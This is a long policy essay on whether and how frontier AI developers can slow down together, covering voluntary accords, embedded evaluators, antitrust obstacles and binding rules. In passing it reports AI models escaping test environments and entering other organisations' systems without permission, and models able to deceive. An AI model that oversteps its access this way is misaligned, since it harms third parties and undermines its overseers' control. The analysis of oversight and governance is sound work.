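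OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This practice is the best recent candidate for a race to the top, since OpenAI adopted a version of it about a month after Anthropic put it into effect. However, a White House accord in September had encouraged similar steps across the industry, so the two companies may have been responding to the same request. The practice is also relatively easy to adopt, because six evaluators do not hold up a training run. It would be more impressive if a rival copied a long delay.

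Embedded evaluators could make a company's later restraint more credible, because they might notice if it resumed training in secret. But they cannot order a pause, and the companies set the limits on their access and could presumably end the arrangements. Evaluators are therefore better able to check a company's claims than to control its actions.

### Can a company hold out?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months. This refutes the simplest version of the argument from competition, that competition never lets a frontier developer stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

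It is less clear that a company could sustain a pause for long. The completed pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks and followed specific failures that the companies could repair. The companies also had reasons besides public safety to repair them, since a model that hacks other firms can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look responsible without slowing down enough to lose customers.

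OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses appear to have overlapped, so each company lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. Even so, when OpenAI described its pause in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly about preparing for similar advances at other companies. If a developer were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 25-day pause would use up more than a quarter of its lead, and a three-month pause would use up all of it. A danger that took a year to fix would be much harder for a company to handle alone than any it has faced so far.

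Some doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think Anthropic's June call for a coordinated brake was genuine and expected Amodei to keep going at full speed. The later pauses count somewhat against this view. But Amodei still describes stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Both companies want to keep building AI, so their pauses are best understood as stops to fix problems before continuing.

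### Does the frontier slow down?

There is little sign that the training pauses slowed AI development in 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in November. These might have come sooner without the pauses, but any effect was probably small compared with the acceleration already under way. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If OpenAI's had too, OpenAI would have to stop for half of every year to return to its earlier rate. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its research.

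Some dangers depend little on what a company's competitors do. The risk that a model will escape from a test environment, for example, depends mainly on how well its developer has secured that environment. OpenAI can reduce the chance of another Hugging Face incident by improving its own security, whatever Google or Anthropic does. For accidents of this kind, the claim that one company's restraint adds little safety is wrong, or at least much too strong.

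The claim that one company can do little alone is more convincing for dangers that come from a capability becoming widely available. If one company keeps a model that can design weapons off the market and another releases a similar one six months later, the six-month delay helps only if others use it to prepare. The same is true of recursive self-improvement if any of several companies could start it, because a pause by one leaves the others free to continue.

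Rivals are also unlikely to respond to a pause they cannot observe. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training for several weeks. Both statements may have been accurate, since the pause covered only some of its training, but a rival that relied on the first would have misjudged what Anthropic was doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic also called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace as soon as possible.

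## Voluntary agreements among companies

A company that slows down alone has to hope that its rivals will do the same. In a joint agreement, each company can promise to slow down only if the others do, so none has to go first. The companies can also agree on what counts as slowing down, when it starts and how each will verify that the others are doing it. Separate promises usually leave these terms undefined. For example, two companies may both promise to test their models thoroughly, but one may mean a week of testing and the other three months.

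In the assurance version of the two-company example, a joint promise is enough if it raises each company's trust in the other from 60 to 70 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing unless breaking it lowers a company's payoff by more than 1.

A voluntary agreement among AI developers can fail in four ways. The companies may be unable to check whether the others are keeping it, or the consequences of breaking it may be too mild. A developer that never joined may overtake those that slow down. Competition law may also forbid the agreement.

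### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises at the White House. These included testing models before release with the help of outsiders, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

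Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers could give credit only for what they could see, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But rivals face the same difficulty, and if they cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise, that promise gives them little reason to keep their own.

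The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies in more countries, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

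As written, this was close to a joint promise to pause, but each company chose its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most of the frameworks did not specify a capability level at which the company would pause.

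These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, and a company could keep its promise to publish one even if the document was poor. The Seoul commitments led a dozen companies to write down how they would handle severe risks, which let outsiders criticise their plans but gave nobody the power to act on the criticism. After Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a detailed safety report, 60 British legislators accused it of breaking its word. Google had described the release as experimental, and no one had the authority to decide whether that was a valid excuse. In February 2026, Anthropic, another signatory, dropped its own promise to pause. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, but the company faced only criticism and no penalty.

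### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies also have a standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum pays for independent safety research through a fund and helps its members agree on general principles. Since March 2025, members have also had a voluntary arrangement for sharing information with one another. Felstead notes that very little is public about how this works.

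This kind of arrangement suits problems where the companies' interests align. A member that finds a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards loses little by warning the others, since it doesn't have to give up a lead, and it gains if they warn it next time. The forum does not set the pace of its members' work, and there is no public record of it penalising a member.

Felstead's list of the members in late 2025 did not include xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. A smaller group can agree more easily, but it leaves more rivals free to carry on as before.

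### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

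Several signatories had recently reported accidents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. The accord's wording, much of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reflects this. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

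1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
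4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as their models improve.

In the third layer, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as designed, but each company designs its own, so one with undemanding controls could pass. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share them with its rivals. An audit can increase rivals' trust in the company only if they learn the result.

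The second and fourth layers depend on executives and directors listening to bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them.

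None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a company could comply fully and still race. The accord is thus mainly a promise to prevent accidents, which each company already has some self-interested reason to do. Amodei, who had called for a slower pace two weeks earlier, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might still face penalties, because US law prohibits deceptive business practices. But the penalties would be for the false claim, so a company could avoid them by openly withdrawing from the accord.

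A company that breaks the accord may also face public anger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But people who distrust AI may blame the whole industry for one company's failure, in which case that company bears only part of the consequences.

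Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the signatories and the Forum's members overlap in only four companies. Zuckerberg's reported part in the drafting may help explain the light terms. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) cited an unnamed source who traced the idea to a state dinner the week before. An agreement prepared in about a week was unlikely to contain detailed inspection rules.

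### What the signatories have done since

The accord contained no dates. On December 3, 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. They agreed on the following deadlines, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
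| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor and then wait a long time for results.

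Still, the accord's dates make it easier to check, because on January 1 anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. The commitment may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already let in embedded evaluators and the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor. It could change more at companies that had no such arrangement.

Before the accord, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies settled their measures and published them. The minimum standards are due in January, and if each company writes its own and keeps them private, outsiders will still be unable to compare them.

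### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The accord does not include a promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly, the promise that matters most to the argument from competition. Such a promise could break US competition law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk under Section 1 because it has made no agreement, but a court could review a promise among rivals to pause.

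Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means the companies get no chance to justify them. These include agreements to fix prices and, ordinarily, agreements to restrict output. If all the leading developers agreed to release new models half as often, customers would wait longer for improvements, and each developer could keep charging for its old models without fear of a better rival. Companies might therefore welcome a pause for reasons unrelated to safety, and a court could not easily tell whether safety was the motive.

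*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, proposes one form a safety pause might take. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the result and stop comparable work too. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

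| Version | Who triggers the pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies contract with one another to stop after a failed test | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who notifies all of them of a failure | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
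| Legal requirement | A law or regulator requires it | None under competition law |

When an agreement is not backed by a law, stronger commitments tend to carry more legal risk. Felstead points out that a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and that each of these also helps prove the companies made an agreement. A vague understanding would be safer in court but much less useful.

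The companies could argue that a court should apply the rule of reason because judges have no experience with this kind of arrangement. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted arguments for the rule of reason, most famously for sports leagues, which cannot offer a competition unless the teams agree on rules. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies' case.

The companies would then have to show that safety counts as a benefit. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat an agreement on AI safety more charitably, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely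 on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. That difference seems real, but a company's lawyers could not count on a court accepting it.

Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might not want to risk a joint slowdown. A losing defendant can owe three times the damage it caused, and customers and state governments can sue as well as federal agencies. In the assurance version of the two-company example, let *L* be the expected legal cost to each company of carrying out a joint slowdown. If both go carefully, each gets 3 − *L* instead of 3. If *p* is the probability that the other company goes carefully, going carefully is worth 1 + (2 − *L*)*p* and going fast is still worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so a company needs *p* to be above 1/(1.5 − *L*). That threshold is two thirds with no legal cost and 80 percent with a cost of 0.25. With a cost of 0.5 or more, going carefully is never the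 better choice, however much the companies trust each other.

White House support would not remove the antitrust risk. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that approval by government officials did not make an illegal agreement legal. Congress would have to change the law to remove that risk.

### Safety standards are easier to defend

An agreement on safety standards restricts competition much less. If companies agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, each can still release its model as soon as it passes, and a company that tests faster or builds safer models gains an advantage. The law also treats such agreements more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the work of standards bodies. Companies that lose an antitrust suit may owe only actual damages instead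 of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

A standard can be hard to distinguish from a pause. If no existing model can pass a required test, the requirement stops every release until someone finds a way to pass. A rule that every model must wait six months after training before release is a delay, even if the companies call it a standard. An agreement to charge more to pay for safety work would be price fixing, even if all the extra money went to safety.

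This distinction partly explains an apparent disagreement between the heads of the leading companies. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the US government grant waivers from competition law, and hoped that developers would agree on both standards and limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Altman is right about testing, monitoring and outside evaluators, but his point does not extend to a joint limit on speed.

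### What an exemption would change

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress extend the research act to output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. The exemption would be public, temporary and subject to review, and would apply only after specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. A separate exemption could cover sharing information about dangers, as a 2015 law already does for cybersecurity threats.

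The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Companies can also ask the department for its view of a particular plan. Either would be quicker than legislation, but official guidance does not stop customers or state governments from suing the companies.

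Lawyers disagree about how large the obstacle is. Felstead considers a formal pausing agreement very risky under current US law. Hua and Belfield (2021), who studied cooperation between AI developers under European competition law in *AI & Antitrust*, focus more on how to design such cooperation so that it is lawful. European law expressly allows some restrictive agreements if they benefit consumers enough, which may explain part of the disagreement. No court has ruled on a safety pause by AI developers, so both views are predictions.

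People also disagree about whether an exemption would be wise. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest in this, because Cohere would probably be outside the group. The objection is still a good one, because companies that may lawfully discuss their release dates could use the same meetings to protect their profits. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion.

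An exemption from competition law would permit companies to slow down together but not require them to. It might, however, let them make their agreement enforceable. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, but if a pause were lawful, companies could sign a contract with heavy damages for cheating. The contract would bind only the companies that signed it, but the damages could make caution the better choice for them even in a prisoner's dilemma, if cheating could be detected. The legal obstacle is therefore an argument for changing competition law, and only indirectly for ordering companies to slow down.

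### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Four years later the main US trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. The programme did not require independent certification for more than a decade.

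*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. King and Lenox attribute the failure to the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

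The same programme seems to have done much better on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Companies chose whether to join, so all these estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between members and non-members.

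The contrast probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Shared codes can help companies do what is already in their interest, but they are much less effective when a company would have to sacrifice something to benefit others.

If this carries over to AI, the September accord could help, because a model that hacks another company also harms the model's own developer. A promise to slow down is more like the codes on pollution, and would probably need inspection and penalties. US nuclear operators accepted regular inspections by an industry institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they did so under a government regulator that could shut down their plants.

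## How a binding rule changes the incentives

The threat of a penalty, such as closing a company's nuclear plant, changes what the company gains by breaking a rule, so the threat can work even if the company does not trust its rivals.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-company example, a company's payoff from going fast is 1 higher than its payoff from going carefully, whatever the other company does. Suppose a law requires both to go carefully. Inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a company that goes fast, which then receives a penalty *F*, in the same units as the payoffs. The expected penalty is *dF*, so going carefully is the better choice when *dF* is greater than 1.

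| Penalty | The chance of detection must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No chance is high enough |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

If the penalty is 3 and inspectors catch half of all violations, going fast carries an average penalty of 1.5. Going fast then yields 2.5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 0.5 instead of 2 against a fast one. Both companies go carefully and get 3 each, compared with 2 without the law, and neither is ever penalized. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that could penalize it.

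That reason disappears if complying costs each company more than 1. Smaller costs also matter, because a company that breaks the law may avoid them. If compliance costs 0.4, a company gains 1.4 by going fast, and a penalty of 3 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 47 percent.

In the assurance version, an expected penalty above 1 makes going carefully the best choice even for a company that is certain its rival will go fast. A smaller penalty still reduces how confident a company must be that its rival will go carefully before it does the same. With a penalty of 0.5, the required probability falls from two thirds to one third.

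### Coverage, detection and size

Suppose the law binds A but not B. The penalty still makes A go carefully while B goes fast, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. The law leaves A worse off and B better off than the 2 each would have had without it, and B's models still reach the frontier. Foreign rivals are the hardest to bind, but a domestic company can also escape a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models below that threshold.

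The longer a violation lasts, the more likely it is to be detected. An inspector with a 5 percent chance of noticing secret racing in any given month has a 46 percent chance of noticing it within a year. If the company races for only three months, the chance falls to 14 percent, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from just over 2 to more than 7.

The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, which may be enormous. In the pacing model, at a hazard of 0.7, a company that raced against a rival that never suspected it gained about 14 percent of its value. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is about $140 billion. If inspectors caught one violator in three, the fine would have to exceed $420 billion to deter the company. Because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, no fine would deter it if the chance of detection were below 14 percent.

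A regulator can instead take away the gain by blocking the model. Blocking alone is not enough, because a company that got caught would be no worse off than one that had been careful all along. The company also has to lose something, such as the money it spent on the training run. If the wasted run costs 2 in the example's units, the company loses that plus the gain of 1, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

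### Who asked for common rules in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that Axios linked to the prisoner's dilemma. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The petition describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow all frontier AI development.

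The petition's signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not necessarily a slowdown, and the petition does not call for a law. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved. The petition is good evidence that many people inside AI companies see a collective action problem, but it gives little support to any particular rule.

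Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wanted governments to make the first step compulsory for other frontier developers. The second step was mainly a call for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law impeded them.

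The essay also responds to the objection that extra time is useless if nobody learns anything from it. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying them revealed little about more dangerous systems. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This judgement is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement of how much a month of delay would improve safety.

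Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed an essay's proposal to pace the AI race within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman's statement that weekend did not commit OpenAI to any particular limit, and a company gives up little by agreeing with an essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives were producing a race to the bottom, but pointed out that the man proposing to pace the race was winning it. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, which is an argument for a law rather than an agreement among companies.

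On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI published more specific proposals. In the second part of the essay, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would be left behind. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify what the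 first limit would be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, but without a way to detect and punish violations, the proposal is closer to a voluntary agreement than to a binding rule.

### Safeguards and speed

Requiring better safeguards and slowing development are separate policies, and a government can adopt either without the other. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns against confusing the two. Someone who opposes detailed safety rules might still want slower progress, for example to give people who defend computer networks more time to prepare.

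| Instrument | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments and disclosure | None directly |
| Embedded evaluators | None directly |
| Audits with power to block | Stops models that fail, but not those that pass |
| Capability thresholds | Stops progress at set levels until safeguards are ready |
| Waiting period | Delays the use of new models in AI research, however safe they are |
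| Supervised industry body | Depends on the rules it adopts |
| Liability and insurance | Indirect, by making risks more expensive |

### Risk assessments and embedded evaluators

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to assess a frontier model's risks at the start of training, at the start of internal use, and before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. The early assessments matter because a company can speed up its research with a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

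Disclosure makes racing harder to hide, though it does not reduce the prize for being first. If the penalty is 3 and disclosure raises the chance of detection from 20 to 40 percent, the expected penalty rises from 0.6 to 1.2, enough for a law that had failed to deter racing to start working. Without a penalty, disclosure helps only companies that would be careful if they knew their rivals were.

The main weakness of a reporting rule is that each company assesses itself. Rivals may also learn from public reports that they are behind and speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that danger, but the regulator would then have to tell the other companies enough to reassure them.

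Embedded evaluators could check what the company reports. They would look at how it trains its models as well as at the finished products. Amodei describes embedding them as the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so a legal duty would matter most at companies that would not invite them. It would also prevent a company from ending the arrangement when the findings became inconvenient. A law could give a regulator the full findings when a company redacts them in public reports, as Anthropic did with METR's findings.

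A small team of evaluators can still miss things in a company with thousands of employees and far more AI agents. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could tell whether development was proceeding safely if AI systems were quickly building their own successors. Evaluators may therefore be least effective when developers would gain the most from racing in secret.

### Audits with the power to block

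In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, and compared frontier models to airliners, which need official approval before carrying passengers. He proposed that qualified outsiders test each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

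A binding rule that requires every model to pass the same tests before release removes the advantage of skipping tests. A company that cuts its own testing from months to days gains nothing, because it cannot release the model until the model passes the required tests. Companies can still compete to pass first, which gives them a reason to invest in safety work as well as speed.

A test before release doesn't restrict what a company does with the model internally. This was a serious gap in Amodei's June proposal, because a company could use a blocked model to build a better one. According to Parekh, the November version closes the gap by giving the government or licensed testers the power to block training as well as release.

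Private auditors create a different problem if companies can choose among them, because a lenient auditor may attract more customers. Supervising the auditors takes considerable expertise, and Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a supervisory body would need to develop and run its own tests, duplicating much of the auditors' work.

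The government could also misuse a power to block. Amodei wants to limit that power to the four risks and protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The concern is reasonable after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Rivals would have less reason to obey a rule if they thought officials applied it selectively.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

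Amodei's fourth principle targets recursive self-improvement. For a set period after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During that wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work.

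A wait slows development more when the new model is more useful for research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast and the company has to wait *w* days before using it, the next model takes 180/*k* + *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
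| 1.2 times as fast | 150 | 152 | 160 | 165 |
| 2 times as fast | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

A 90-day wait before companies can use a new model for research barely slows development when each model improves research only slightly, but makes it more than five times slower when a model speeds it up tenfold. Few other rules automatically become stricter as the danger grows. The wait doesn't affect progress that companies make without the newest model, so it does little to slow development that depends mainly on people and computing power.

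A waiting period also reduces the fear that a small lead will turn into an unbeatable one. In the tenfold case, if each model took 18 days, a company three months ahead could build five more before its rival caught up. With a 90-day wait, it could not finish even the first. The leader would still be ahead, because the follower would have to wait too, but both would have less reason to panic.

Violations would be hard to detect. Anyone at the company could ask the new model for help with an experiment, and safety research often makes models more capable too. A wait lasts at most 90 days, so inspectors would have little time to notice. Developers could also avoid the wait by training a series of models, each improved too little to trigger it.

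*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a study of a California bill with a similar waiting period, describes two other loopholes. The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a new model below that limit may already be better than the older, larger ones that companies could use during the wait. Start-ups could also do AI research with a developer's newest model straight away, and their results might reach the developer. The analysts support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws.

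Lifland and colleagues would combine the wait with a cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for research. A cap slows development immediately, while a wait has most of its effect once AI does most of the research. Leicht warns that limits on resources also seem fairly easy to game.

Anthropic alone adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait in the 60 to 90 days it recommended for everyone, as one would expect if competition discourages a company from waiting alone. Competition may not be the only reason, since Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment that may grow longer. Anthropic was still willing to accept some disadvantage alone, since it also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more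 than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Capability thresholds and perplexity

The fifth principle in Amodei's outline and the main idea in OpenAI's would both require a developer to stop at certain levels of capability until its safeguards had caught up. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

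A binding threshold takes away the reward for crossing a dangerous line without safeguards. Companies can still race towards the line, but the leader may have to wait there while others catch up, so reaching it first is worth less. The first company to demonstrate good safeguards crosses next. The limits are supposed to loosen as safety methods improve, so companies would also have a strong incentive to argue that their methods had improved.

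Any such rule needs a measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

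OpenAI measures this on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The scores below are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score to a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
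|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, because a company that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model without using more computers, but the model's perplexity score would still improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on.

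However, it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models by the same methods.

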